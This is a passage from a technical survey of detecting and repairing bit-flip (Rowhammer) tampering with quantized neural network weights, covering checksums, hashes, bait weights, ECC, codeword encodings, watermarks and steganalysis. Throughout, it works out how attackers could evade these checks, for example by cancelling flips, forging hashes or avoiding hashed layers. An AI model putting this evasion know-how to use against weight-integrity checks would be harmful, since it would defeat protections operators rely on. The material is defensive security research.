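|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, RADAR | 0.060 s | 1.8% | 5.6 KB |
| ResNet-18, 13-bit CRC | 0.317 s | 9.7% | 36.4 KB |
| ResNet-20, RADAR | 3.5 ms | 5.3% | 8.2 KB |
| ResNet-20, 7-bit CRC | 17.9 ms | 27% | 28.7 KB |

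The smaller network needs more storage for checksums because its groups hold 8 weights instead of 512. The abstract reports an added time below 1% for ResNet-18, but that is the 0.58% for the version without interleaving, which spreads neighbouring weights across different groups. The tests against informed attackers depend on interleaving, so the 1.8% added time with it is the fairer figure.

RADAR is about five times as fast as the CRC, but it misses 127 in 128 single flips of the bottom bit, while the CRC catches any single flip in all eight bit planes. A CRC limited to the top bits would be a fairer comparison, and Li and colleagues estimate that it would still take 0.315 seconds and 28.0 KB on ResNet-18.

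### When the attacker knows about the checksum

Li and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows that a checksum protects the top bits but doesn't know the key or the grouping. In one test on ResNet-20, the attacker made ten flips chosen by progressive bit search, plus ten more in the opposite direction to restore the sums. Detection dropped sharply without interleaving, but with it RADAR detected about the same share of flips as in an ordinary attack, because the flips meant to cancel each other were usually in different groups.

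An attacker can also avoid the top bits and flip lower ones. On ResNet-20, about 30 flips in bit 6 did as much damage as ten in the top bit. To detect this, Li and colleagues propose storing a third bit, $\lfloor M/64 \rfloor \bmod 2$, which changes with any single flip in bit 6 and doubles the chance of detection in each lower bit plane. The third bit increases checksum storage by half.

Avoiding the top bit helps the attacker less than one might expect. Each flip in bit 6 has an even chance of passing the two-bit check, so 30 flips in different groups all pass with probability $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion. Moving to lower bits makes each flip harder to detect but requires more of them. For $n$ flips in bit $j$, all in different groups, the chance that none raises an alarm is

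$$\left(1 - \frac{2^j}{128}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-n\,2^j/128} \quad \text{for small } 2^j/128,$$

which depends mainly on the total number of steps moved. Thirty flips in bit 6 move the weights by 1,920 steps in total. Spreading the same movement over 1,920 bottom-bit flips would succeed about three times in ten million. The two-bit check would therefore almost certainly raise an alarm, but it would flag only about half of the groups with a flip in bit 6. The third bit is useful mainly for recovery.

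*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) presents a backdoor attack through memory and argues that such an attack can bypass RADAR if the attack's search excludes top bits. By the same calculation, that holds only for attacks with few flips in low positions. Five flips in bit 4 would go unnoticed about half the time, and 50 would go unnoticed about once in 800 attempts.

A more basic objection is that an attacker who can flip bits in the weights could also flip bits in the checksums. Li and colleagues answer that the checksums stay in on-chip SRAM, while Rowhammer affects DRAM. This works only if the device reserves protected memory for the checksums, because an ordinary cache can write its contents back to DRAM. The key and the grouping need the same protection, since an attacker who has both can construct cancelling pairs.

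### HASHTAG and the collision chance of eight bits

RADAR checks every layer weakly. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, made the opposite choice and check a few layers more thoroughly, with one 8-bit hash per layer. They use the Pearson hash, which works through the weights one byte at a time. It relies on a table $T$ that lists the 256 possible byte values in random order:

$$h_i = T(h_{i-1} \oplus x_i).$$

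The program XORs each weight $x_i$ with the current hash, looks up the result in the table, and uses the value there as the new hash. The value after the last weight is the layer's hash.

This hash always detects a change to a single weight, whichever bits are changed. The change alters the input to the table, and since no two entries are equal, the output differs too. The later weights are unchanged, so every later output also differs from the original, including the final hash.

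A second changed weight can bring the two calculations back together. If $h_{n-1}$ and $\tilde h_{n-1}$ are the original and altered values just before it, the hash comes out right only if the new weight is

$$\tilde x_n = x_n \oplus h_{n-1} \oplus \tilde h_{n-1}.$$

Only one of the 256 byte values satisfies this, so the chance of a collision is 1/256, or about 0.4%. The chance is the same for any larger number of changed weights. If an attack changes several weights in each of $l$ hashed layers, it escapes detection with probability $(1/256)^l$. Simulated changes to a string of 1,000 bytes gave the same collision rate.

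An attacker who knows the table and the order in which the program reads the weights can also use the equation to forge the hash by changing one more weight. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker may have the table, so the protection depends on keeping the reading order secret. They store the hashes in on-chip SRAM if the device has it. For other devices, they argue that the hashes are hard to target with Rowhammer because they take up less than 5 KB.

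They attacked six 8-bit image classifiers 50 times each and report a 100% detection rate. That result is compatible with a collision chance of 0.4%, because if each attack had that chance of escaping, 50 attacks in a row would all be detected 82% of the time. Detecting 50 out of 50 attacks rules out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 6%. The calculated 1/256 is therefore more informative about the hash than the measured 100%. An attacker who can keep trying different flips in one layer would succeed after about 256 attempts on average, so a device should respond to repeated alarms, for example by changing the reading order.

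The larger gap is in the layers without a hash. Reaching 100% detection took one hashed layer for AlexNet and VGG-11, two for ResNet-18 and ResNet-20, three for ResNet-34 and five for MobileNetV2. On ResNet-18, that leaves 19 of 21 layers unchecked. Javaheripi and Koushanfar had to hash seven layers to catch every flip instead of just one per attack.

They choose the layers by estimating how much the network's loss $L$ would change if a weight $p$ became $-p$:

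$$S(p) \propto \left(p\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}\right)^2 .$$

A layer's score is the average of its five highest values. For fixed-point weights this is a rough model, because flipping the top bit moves a weight by 128 steps whatever its size. The score underrates weights near zero, where most flips in the simulated attacks fell. Even so, the two ResNet-20 layers with the highest scores received most of the flips.

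Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, question whether anyone can choose the layers in advance. They ran progressive bit search on ResNet-20 three times with different input images, and no layer received a flip in all three runs. This is consistent with HASHTAG's result, since two layers can cover three attacks together even if neither covers all three alone. An attacker who avoids the hashed layers is a more serious problem. Javaheripi and Koushanfar allow the attacker to know which layers are hashed, but they tested ordinary progressive bit search, which doesn't try to avoid them. Yao and colleagues' repeated attacks on VGG-16 stayed effective after they excluded all bits found earlier, which suggests that other effective attacks exist.

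HASHTAG's comparison with RADAR also needs care. Javaheripi and Koushanfar took RADAR's results from the original paper instead of running it, and report that HASHTAG is 175 to 183 times as fast relative to inference time. Slow inference makes any added time look small by this measure, and their ResNet-18 baseline took 20.9 seconds on the processor, compared with 3.27 seconds in the RADAR simulation. On the board's GPU, where inference took 198.5 milliseconds, hashing two layers took 0.7 milliseconds, or about 0.35% of inference time. That is still a small overhead, and each hashed layer needs only 257 bytes of storage.

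### Weight encoding

*Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (Liu, Wen and Wang, 2020) narrows the check further, to the most sensitive weights. A small single-layer network with secret parameters turns these weights into a binary code. The detector then measures the Hamming distance between this code and a stored one.

The method is meant to tell attacks from random memory errors, which RADAR and HASHTAG don't attempt. It relies on the tendency of an attack's flips to fall close together among the sensitive weights. Liu, Wen and Wang report that it separates the two accurately. The results that Javaheripi and Koushanfar quote from the paper are more mixed:

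| Network | Attacks detected | False alarms | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 96% | 12% | 47 KB |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 4% | 302 KB |
| MobileNetV2 | 100% | 6% | 26 KB |

RADAR and HASHTAG have no false alarms, because unchanged weights always give the same sum or hash. A code computed with fixed parameters also stays the same if the weights do, so the false alarms in the table presumably come from networks with random flips, which the method should have ignored. If so, the 12% measures how often the method mistakes random flips for deliberate ones, and isn't comparable with HASHTAG's 0%.

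The method does not check any of the other weights. *Don't Knock!* estimates from the original overhead figures that extending it to all of ResNet-34 would take about 375 MB. A complete trusted copy of the network's 8-bit weights would take only 22 MB and would catch every flip.

### Planting weights that attract attacks

HASHTAG and weight encoding have to predict which weights an attack will target, whereas NeuroPots tries to steer the attack toward weights the defender has chosen. Liu and colleagues pick a few neurons, multiply their outputs by a factor $\gamma$, and divide the weights applied to those outputs by $\gamma$. The network still computes nearly the same results, but flips in these weights do more damage.

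Suppose a neuron outputs 1 and the weight applied to it is stored as 60, so it contributes 60 steps to the next sum. With $\gamma = 2$, the output becomes 2 and the weight becomes 30, so the contribution is still 60. Flipping the top bit of the original weight changes it to −68, which lowers the contribution by 128. Flipping the top bit of the altered weight changes it to −98, so the contribution becomes −196, a drop of 256. Progressive bit search looks for the most damaging flips, so it tends to choose the altered weights.

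The detector adds up the bait weights in each filter, a small block of weights in an image classifier, and compares the total with a stored total. If they differ, it restores the filter from a clean copy in a trusted execution environment. For ResNet-34, the bait makes up about 0.5% of the weights, the clean copy takes 99 KB, and the check adds 0.69 milliseconds to a 13.45-millisecond inference. The totals use no secret key, so top-bit flips in opposite directions within one filter would cancel out, as 5 and −3 did above.

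Liu and colleagues tested six 8-bit networks, with 50 runs of each basic attack on each network. The detection rate was 100% for the basic attacks and for four others in which the attacker knew about the bait but not its location. In one of these, the attacker avoided the 2% of weights with the largest gradients. In another, the attacker ran the search 50 times, then avoided every neuron it had hit more than twice. Repair was less reliable. Accuracy returned to within 3 points of the original in 85% to 90% of the basic attacks and 75% to 82% of those in which the attacker knew about the bait. Many attacks included flips outside the bait, and the detector can't repair those.

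Making the bait attractive also makes the network easier to break, a drawback the other checks don't have. When the attack could flip only one bit per memory page, it needed an average of 5 flips to ruin ResNet-20 with bait and 16 without. For VGG-16, it needed 22 with bait and 41 without. If the detector fails or someone turns it off, the network is therefore more vulnerable than it was before the bait was added. The changes also lower accuracy by up to about two percentage points, with MobileNetV2 falling from 71.89% to 69.96%.

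An attacker who knows exactly where the bait is can avoid it, and the checksum then detects nothing. In response, Liu and colleagues treat whole sensitive layers as bait and make other important neurons less sensitive by setting $\gamma$ below 1. This raised the number of bit flips needed on ResNet-20 from 14 to between 82 and 243, depending on how many neurons they altered, but it did not make the attack easier to detect.

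Liu and colleagues also tested weight encoding and found that it detected fewer attacks than NeuroPots and took much longer, roughly 90 to 100 times as long on AlexNet. Two of them had written the earlier paper on weight encoding, so they had no reason to treat it unfairly as a rival's work, though they did have a newer method to promote.

### Attacks with only one flip

The detection rates above mostly come from attacks with several flips, which give a check several chances to raise an alarm. A single flip gives it one:

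| Method | Weights it covers | One top-bit flip | One bottom-bit flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | All | Always detected | Detected 1 time in 128 |
| HASHTAG | One to five layers in its cheapest settings | Detected only in those layers | Detected only in those layers |
| NeuroPots | The bait, about 0.5% of ResNet-34 | Detected only in the bait | Detected only in the bait |

In the attack by Dong, Qiu and colleagues, the publisher prepares a network so that about one bit flip triggers a planned mistake. The attacker chooses the flip before the defender adds any check, so bait can't influence that choice. HASHTAG would detect the flip only if it fell in a hashed layer, and RADAR would be guaranteed to detect it only if it hit the top bit.

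RADAR could close this gap for the weights by storing the lowest eight bits of each sum, rather than two bits. This would catch any single-bit flip, because such a flip changes the sum by a power of two from 1 to 128, which is never a multiple of 256. For ResNet-18 with groups of 512, the checksums would take about 22 KB, four times RADAR's storage but still less than the CRC. Pairs of flips in the same group could still cancel, so the key and the secret grouping would remain necessary.

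## Check bits stored with or inside the weights

RADAR and HASHTAG keep their checksums on the processor chip, where Rowhammer can't flip them. Error-correcting memory stores its check bits in the same vulnerable chips as the data. It relies on valid bit patterns differing in enough positions that a few flips can't turn one into another. The check bits also allow the memory to repair damage, which a short checksum can't do.

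### Code distance

A code defines which bit patterns, called codewords, may appear in memory. Its distance is the smallest number of bit flips that turns one codeword into another. Storing a bit four times gives the codewords 0000 and 1111, so the distance is 4.

Suppose the memory held 0000. After one flip it might hold 0100, which is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the decoder restores the right value. After two flips it might hold 0110, which is equally far from both, so the decoder can only report an error. After three flips it might hold 0111, which is closer to 1111, so the decoder changes the value to 1111 and reports a successful repair, although the value is wrong.

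In general, a code of distance $d$ can correct up to $t$ flips and still detect up to $e$ flips, where $e \ge t$, if

$$t + e < d .$$

Using the decoder to correct flips reduces the number it can detect. With a minimum distance of $d = 4$, it can correct one flip and detect two, or correct none and detect up to three.

### The usual memory code

Storing four copies of every bit would take far too much memory, so most error-correcting memory uses a SECDED (single error correction, double error detection) code, which has the same Hamming distance with far fewer check bits.

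A small version for one 8-bit weight uses twelve positions, numbered 1 to 12. Positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 hold check bits, and the other eight hold the weight, starting with its most significant bit at position 3. The encoder chooses the check bits so that the position numbers of all the 1s XOR to zero. A thirteenth bit, at position 0, makes the total number of 1s even.

The weight 85 (0101 0101) has 1s at positions 5, 7, 10 and 12. These XOR to 4, so the encoder sets the check bit at position 4. That makes five 1s, so it also sets the bit at position 0. When the memory reads the word back, the decoder repeats both calculations:

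| Positions flipped | Number of 1s | XOR of positions | Decoder's response | Weight returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Even | 0 | Accepts the word | 85 |
| 3 (the top bit) | Odd | 3 | Flips position 3 back | 85 |
| 3 and 5 | Even | 6 | Reports an uncorrectable error | None |
| 3, 5 and 10 | Odd | 12 | Flips position 12, reports a correction | −112 |
| 3, 5 and 11 | Odd | 13 | Reports an error, as there is no position 13 | None |

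In the fourth row, the decoder adds a fourth wrong bit to the existing three, which produces a valid codeword. Of the 286 ways to flip three of the 13 bits, 220 end in a false correction like this one.

Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. Eight data bits need five check bits, while 64 need only eight. The drawback is that a longer word is more likely to contain two flipped bits.

### Rowhammer on GPU memory, 2025 to April 2026

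In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer flips in GDDR6, a type of memory used in many workstation GPUs. With ECC off, they found eight flips in four memory banks of one NVIDIA RTX A6000, no two of them in the same row. A single flip lowered the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. These networks used 16-bit floating-point weights and the flip changed the top exponent bit, so the accuracy losses don't apply to 8-bit integer weights.

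ECC would have corrected all eight flips. NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn it on, according to The Hacker News (2025). Hu, Brown and colleagues point out in *GDDRHammer* that ECC is off by default on GPUs with GDDR6 because it uses memory and reduces speed.

Three more attacks followed in April 2026. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu and colleagues produced an average of 129 flips per bank on an A6000. They also tested 25 cards from two generations and found nearly all of the A6000s vulnerable. In *GeForge*, Wan showed that the RTX 3060 was also vulnerable. *GPUBreach* found 5.6 flips per bank. All three attacks used the flips to take control of the machine, but none got past ECC, which still seemed a sufficient defence.

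### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

That changed in August 2026. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced thousands of flips per bank on four NVIDIA workstation cards. They first ran the tests with ECC off and counted how often several flips fell within the same 16 bytes, the amount of data they believe one check byte covers:

| Card | Average flips per bank | Double flips in four banks | Triple flips in four banks |
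|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 53 | 0 |

The four cards had about 189,000 flips in total, and fewer than 800 were in the same 16-byte block as another flip. ECC that corrects one flip per block would therefore have repaired more than 99% of the flips.

Lin and colleagues then repeated the test with ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in a cloud whose provider doesn't let customers enable ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes a takeover with ECC enabled on all four cards, which goes beyond what the researchers tested. On the A6000, the researchers found 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, about one an hour, and one case where it miscorrected three flipped bits. As in the small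 example, the hardware flipped a fourth bit, whose position depended only on the other three, and counted the event as a successful correction.

NVIDIA hasn't published its error-correcting code. From the pattern of errors, Lin and colleagues infer that each check byte gives 16 bytes of data SECDED protection, which corrects every single-bit flip and detects every double flip. This can't be exactly right, because SECDED protection for 128 data bits takes at least nine check bits, and a byte has eight. Either the code protects data in larger blocks, or some double flips are miscorrected as if they were single flips.

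After an uncorrectable error, the GPU stops every running program and doesn't work again until someone resets it. The driver logs which byte was affected, and at the next reset the GPU replaces the faulty memory row with a spare. Each bank has eight spares. On the A6000, the ninth error in a bank set a failure flag within 18 hours. Programs already running on the GPU can use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before they are stopped, and the failed attempt to correct the error often adds more wrong bits. Each error had 2 to 13 wrong bits, with an average of about five.

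Corrected errors leave much less evidence. The GPU counts them without recording where they happened, and the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. A miscorrected triple flip adds one to the same counter, so it looks like an ordinary correction. A sudden rise in the count is still a useful warning, because an attacker searching for a triple flip will cause many single flips.

OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, summarises NVIDIA's security notice on GPUThor. NVIDIA still recommends ECC but says it isn't a complete defence. It advises operators to watch for corrected and uncorrectable errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the tested cards that use HBM, the memory in most data-centre GPUs, or the newer GDDR6X.

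Progressive bit search usually scatters its flips, and ECC corrects isolated ones. To change an 8-bit weight without triggering a reset, an attacker would generally need three flips within the same 16 bytes, which hold 16 weights, in positions that ECC miscorrects. GPUThor found one such place in four banks of the A6000, and Lin and colleagues used it to take control of the host computer, not to alter a network. ECC therefore makes it much harder to change chosen weights silently, but gives an attacker an easy way to keep crashing the GPU.

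### Codewords in place of two's complement

SECDED protects the top and bottom bits of a weight equally. In a 4-bit two's complement weight, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so flipping the top bit turns one into the other. DeepNcode, by Velčický and colleagues, stores each weight as a longer codeword and assigns codewords so that the changes attackers favour require many bit flips. In their example with 7-bit codewords, turning 5 into −3 requires flipping all seven bits.

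Not every pair of values can be that far apart. Each 7-bit pattern has only one exact opposite, and any set of 16 7-bit codewords must include a pair that differs by at most three bits. An attacker who knows the code could look for changes that need fewer flips, so the minimum distance between codewords gives a more dependable guarantee than the distance between favoured pairs.

Velčický and colleagues evaluated the encoding on three image classifiers with three published attacks. Averaged over the networks, the number of bit flips needed for an attack rose by a factor of 6.6 to 7.6 for 4-bit weights and 11.3 to 12.4 for 8-bit weights, depending on the attack. The encoding doesn't change the network's accuracy or require retraining, but the weights take up 50% to 125% more memory.

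The factor of 12.4 probably understates the difficulty on real memory, because several of those flips have to hit the same codeword, which is at most a few bytes long. GPUThor's tests with ECC off found only two cases of three flips within 16 bytes, out of about 189,000 flips. An attack with a laser or another precise tool might not face this limit.

The scheme also depends on the routine that turns codewords back into integers. Velčický and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter this routine, because small devices usually keep programs in flash memory, which Rowhammer doesn't affect. On a server, program code is in ordinary main memory, where the attacks on compiled networks flipped bits.

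### Check bits hidden in other layers

Rahaman and colleagues avoid the extra memory by storing check bits inside the network. Their scheme, SANAI, injects errors into one layer at a time to find which layers are sensitive. It protects the top three to five bits of the weights in those layers and hides the check bits in the low bits of less sensitive layers. A secret key determines how to read the hidden bits and, when the scheme defends against an attacker, which weights share a codeword.

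The scheme uses a BCH code, a type of code that can correct many flips per codeword. In one setting, the top four bits of 12 weights form 48 data bits. The code adds 88 check bits and can correct 12 flips. If the check bits themselves are free of errors and each data bit flips with probability $p$, the repair fails with probability

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{i=13}^{48} \binom{48}{i} p^i (1-p)^{48-i} .$$

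At a bit-error rate of 12%, a codeword has 5.8 wrong data bits on average, and the repair fails about once in 290 cases. At 20%, the repair fails 15% of the time.

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal at error rates up to 12%, for both image classifiers and language models. The detailed results are less uniform:

| Image classifier, 8-bit weights | Accuracy without errors | At 12% error rate |
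|---|---|---|
| MaxViT-T, ImageNet | 88.14% | 87.55% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.83% | 80.88% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.09% | 93.06% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.59% | 77.89% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 62.86% | 53.22% |

The tests with random errors in language models stop at an error rate of 8%. At that rate, the larger models still predicted text about as well as before, but GPT-2 had failed. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 42.9 to 1,909.

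The error rates in the table apply only to the protected layers, which hold between 19% and 44% of each network's weights. Rahaman and colleagues assume that the carrier layers have no errors. A designer could arrange this by running part of the memory at a safer voltage, but ordinary memory faults also occur in the layers that hold check bits. When the carrier layers had errors too, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a 12% error rate was 89.3%, compared with 10.8% without protection. This is surprisingly high, because a codeword with all 136 bits exposed has 16 flips on average, and by the same formula more than four in five repairs should fail.

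The assumption did not fully hold in one test of language models. The carriers ran out of space, so some check bits were stored in the protected layers, where they were exposed to errors. At an error rate of 6%, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 77.9% to 51.9%.

Against deliberate attacks, how the key assigns weights to codewords matters more than the strength of the code. After 500 flips chosen by progressive bit search, an unprotected ResNet-18 had 10.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With codewords that each covered neighbouring weights, 22 codewords received more flips than the code could correct, and accuracy was still 10.1%. Using the key to scatter neighbouring weights over different codewords left no codeword with more than three flips, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

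An attacker who flips only top bits can't overload the code for 12 weights. Each weight has one top bit, so a codeword gets at most 12 flips, the most it can correct. To overload the code, the attacker has to flip a second protected bit in at least one weight.

Rahaman and colleagues tested an attacker who knew this, on the small language model Qwen2-0.5B. Without any defence, 26 bit flips ruined the model. With codewords made up of neighbouring weights, the attacker needed about 600 errors to do the same damage. When the weights were scattered and the key was secret, the model recovered completely at every level tested, up to 1,300 errors. When the attacker also had the key, codewords failed again, although the damage was smaller than with neighbouring weights.

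None of this protects the top bits of the carrier layers. In one ImageNet test, SANAI repaired every codeword after a 500-flip attack on ResNet-18, but accuracy was still only 1.5% because the attack had also changed weights in the 90% of the network that had no protection. At most about 48% of the weights can have their check bits hidden in clean carriers, and 4-bit weights have too little room for the scheme.

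### Fragile watermarks

A watermark is a pattern hidden in a network's weights. Owners usually want one that survives fine-tuning, so they can prove where a copied network came from. A fragile watermark is meant to break when anyone changes the weights, so a program can detect tampering by checking whether the mark is still there.

For a block of 16 8-bit weights, the owner uses a secret key to compute a 16-bit authentication code from the top seven bits of every weight, then writes one bit of the code into the bottom bit of each weight. This changes about half the weights by one step and needs no extra memory. If somebody later changes any of the top seven bits, the new code matches the stored one with a probability of $2^{-16}$, or one in 65,536. If somebody changes only the bottom bits, the codes never match, so the change is always detected. A block of 128 weights has room for a 128-bit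 code, which is much harder to guess but locates the change less precisely. The accelerator design by Qi and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also hides its short codes in low bits to avoid using extra memory.

The mark has to depend on the bits it protects. Fine-tuning would break a fixed secret pattern in the bottom bit plane, but flipping the top bit of a weight would leave the pattern intact, so the check would miss the most damaging attacks.

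Rahaman and colleagues simulated two hardware checkers that show how much the choice of mark matters. Both hide their marks in the weights and check blocks of 16 weights as the processor reads them:

| Bit flipped | Checker A detects | Checker B detects |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (top) | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 50.4% |
| 0 | 100% | 1.4% |

Checker B reads its mark from a sum of the weights, each multiplied by a secret sign. Flipping one top bit moves the sum by 128 steps, which leaves the reading unchanged, so the checker misses every such flip. Checker A uses a BCH code with 14 check bits, stored in the bottom bits of 14 of the 16 weights. By that count, the code doesn't cover the bottom bits of the other two weights, so a flip there should go undetected, despite the 100% in the table.

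Checker A only detects errors and leaves repairs to software. A version that tried to repair them in hardware silently miscorrected 44% to 47% of the blocks with more flips than it could correct. The code has distance 5, so when used only for detection it catches any four flips among the bits it covers. The checker XORs the check bits with a secret sequence before storing them and again when reading them, so the sequence cancels out, as the original weights did in the CRC forgery. An attacker who knows the code but not the secret key can therefore pick five flips in one block that the checker won't detect, a weakness that an authentication code doesn't have.

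Like other keyed codes, a fragile watermark misses changes to anything it doesn't cover, such as scale factors, biases or program code. It also misses swaps and rollbacks of marked blocks unless it includes each block's position and version.

Fine-tuning or requantisation also breaks the mark, so the owner has to renew it. SANAI's hidden check bits are more durable and stayed readable through ten rounds of fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates, but they still describe the old weights. For example, if fine-tuning moves a protected weight from 0 to −1, its code changes from 0000 0000 to 1111 1111. If the decoder then resets the top three bits using the old check bits, the code becomes 0001 1111, which changes the weight to 31.

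## Looking for tampering without the original weights

All the checks so far need something recorded before the tampering, even if it is only two bits per group. Somebody who downloads an unsigned 8-bit model, or recovers one from an old device, may have a single set of weights and nothing to compare it with. They can only test how far the weights depart from what they would expect of untouched weights. For example, they would expect most weights to lie near zero, with the counts falling off smoothly on either side. Such a test misses tampering that preserves the expected pattern, and it raises false alarms on untouched networks that don't follow it.

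A bit-flip attack may change ten weights by a large amount, while hiding data such as malware or stolen files in a network may change a large share of the weights by one or two fixed-point steps. Hiding data inside other data is called steganography, and detecting it is called steganalysis.

### Range and outlier checks

A range check looks for impossible values. Fixed-point weights have almost none, apart from −128 in formats that exclude it. An outlier check looks for improbable values instead, usually by computing how many standard deviations a weight $q$ lies from the layer's mean $\mu$:

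$$z = \frac{q - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

In a layer with a mean of zero and $\sigma = 20$ steps, flipping the top bit of a weight of 5 changes it to −123, so $z$ is about −6.2. If a million weights follow a bell curve, the chance that any of them lies this far out is less than one in a thousand, so the flip looks easy to find.

The usual choice of scale factor makes tampering hard to detect by counting large weights. It maps the largest weight in each layer to 127, the end of the range. Among a million normally distributed weights, the largest is typically 4.9 standard deviations from the mean, so $\sigma$ is about 26 steps and about 220 untouched weights have a magnitude of 96 or more. Flipping the top bit of a weight between −32 and 32, the range where most flips fell in the simulated attacks, also produces a magnitude of about 96 or more. Ten such flips would raise the count from 220 to 230, but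 the count varies by about 15 by chance alone. Using a separate scale factor for each channel makes detection even harder, since a channel of only 512 weights already has about ten of that size.

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) uses an outlier filter for repair. It stores the original mean and standard deviation of each layer, and in layers that another test has flagged, it resets extreme weights to the mean. After an attack flipped the sign bits of 100 large weights in a 32-bit ResNet-18, the repair raised accuracy from 29.3% to 46.9%, compared with 93.1% before the attack. The paper describes these weights as exactly the outliers that the filter should catch. But flipping the sign of a floating-point weight leaves its magnitude unchanged, so in a layer centred on zero, the filter would have reset the same weights before the attack. The method should work better on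 fixed-point weights, because flipping the sign bit usually changes their magnitude.

### Comparing histograms

A histogram records how often each of the 256 values occurs in a layer. One way to compare it with an expected histogram is to add up the differences between the shares $p_q$ and $r_q$ of each value:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q |p_q - r_q| .$$

The result is the share of weights that would have to change for the histograms to match. The expected histogram can come from a fitted curve, another layer or a similar network. *Purified and Unified Steganographic Network* (2024), which hides one network inside another, proposes using the distance between two networks' weight distributions as a detection test. It also notes that almost all existing steganalysis tools are for images, video and text.

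Ten bit flips among a million weights change $D$ by at most 0.00001. Even if the weights follow a bell curve with $\sigma = 20$, random variation alone would make their histogram differ from that curve by about 0.004. This is 400 times the largest change the flips can cause, so $D$ can't reveal the attack.

Histograms are better at revealing a change to the whole layer. Suppose somebody converts stored integers from a scale factor of 0.005 to 0.004 without going back to the original weights. Each integer is multiplied by 1.25 and rounded, so 5 becomes 6, 6 becomes 8, and no weight has the value 7. The same thing happens throughout the layer, leaving a gap in the histogram at one value in five. The gaps show that somebody quantised the weights twice, but doing so is usually harmless.

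### Frequency and entropy of each bit plane

If a share $f$ of the bits in a plane are 1s, the entropy of the plane is

$$H = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f).$$

The entropy of a bit plane is 0 when all its bits are equal and 1 when half of them are 1s. In two's complement, every plane of a layer centred on zero has about as many 1s as 0s, so natural weights have an entropy close to 1 in every plane, as random data does. Even a plane with 51% 1s has an entropy of 0.9997.

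Comparing two planes gives more information. In a small weight, the bits just below the top bit match it, as in 0000 0101 for 5 and 1111 1101 for −3. With $\sigma = 20$, bit 6 differs from the top bit in only about 1,400 of a million weights. Flipping the top bit of a small weight always creates such a difference. For example, 5 becomes 1000 0101. But ten flips would raise the count only from 1,400 to 1,410, and chance moves it by about 37, so this test has the same problem as the outlier check.

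The frequency of 1s can reveal hidden data only if that data has unequal numbers of 1s and 0s. In plain ASCII text, every eighth bit is 0, so text written into the bottom plane lowers the share of 1s. Encrypted data has about as many 1s as 0s, as did the bits it replaced, so it barely changes the share.

### The chi-square test for hidden data

Random data hidden in the bottom bits leaves a trace in the counts of neighbouring values. The codes for 32 and 33 differ only in the bottom bit, so overwriting that bit turns a weight with either value into 32 if the hidden bit is 0 and 33 if it is 1. Random hidden bits therefore make the two counts about equal, whatever they were before. The same happens to every pair $2k$ and $2k+1$.

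The chi-square statistic measures how far the two counts $a$ and $b$ are from equality. Equality would put $(a+b)/2$ weights at each value, and the statistic simplifies to

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}.$$

In a layer of 1.88 million weights with $\sigma = 20$, about 10,400 weights should have the value 32 and about 9,600 the value 33. These counts give a statistic of $800^2/20{,}000 = 32$. After overwriting, both counts are close to 10,000 and the statistic is 1 on average. Counts of 10,070 and 9,930, for example, give 0.98.

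Low chi-square values across many pairs are suspicious. Large values are normal here, although in most uses of the test they are the warning sign. A low value for a single pair is weak evidence, because 0 and 1, for example, are about equally common in any layer centred on zero.

In an untouched layer of $n$ weights that follow a bell curve, the statistics for all pairs add up to the number of pairs plus about

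$$\frac{n}{4\sigma^2}.$$

For a million weights with $\sigma = 20$, this excess is 625. The inspector needs no original to know what total to expect, because the layer contains its own control. Overwriting evens out 20 and 21 but not 19 and 20, which belong to different pairs. It even makes the difference between 19 and 20 larger. In an untouched layer, both ways of pairing the values give about the same total. These are calculated totals for 60 pairs around zero in a layer of a million weights:

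| Weights with an overwritten bottom bit | Total for pairs such as 20 and 21 | Total for pairs such as 19 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | 670 |
| 10% | 550 | 790 |
| 50% | 210 | 1,430 |
| All | 60 | 2,490 |

Each total in the first two rows varies by about 50 by chance, so data in 10% of the weights is close to the least the comparison can detect. Weights in real layers are distributed less regularly than a bell curve, which raises that minimum.

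The excess is smaller in smaller layers and larger when the steps are coarser. For 10,000 8-bit weights with $\sigma = 20$, it is 6, too small to stand out from random variation. For 1,000 4-bit weights with $\sigma = 2.5$, it is about 40 across only eight pairs. A thousand 4-bit weights can therefore be enough to detect a fully overwritten bottom plane.

The test fails for weights stored in 32-bit floating point. The lowest bit of a typical weight represents such a small step that the standard deviation of a layer is on the order of ten million steps, and few values occur more than once. The lowest bits of untouched weights already look random, so the test cannot detect when they have been replaced with random data.

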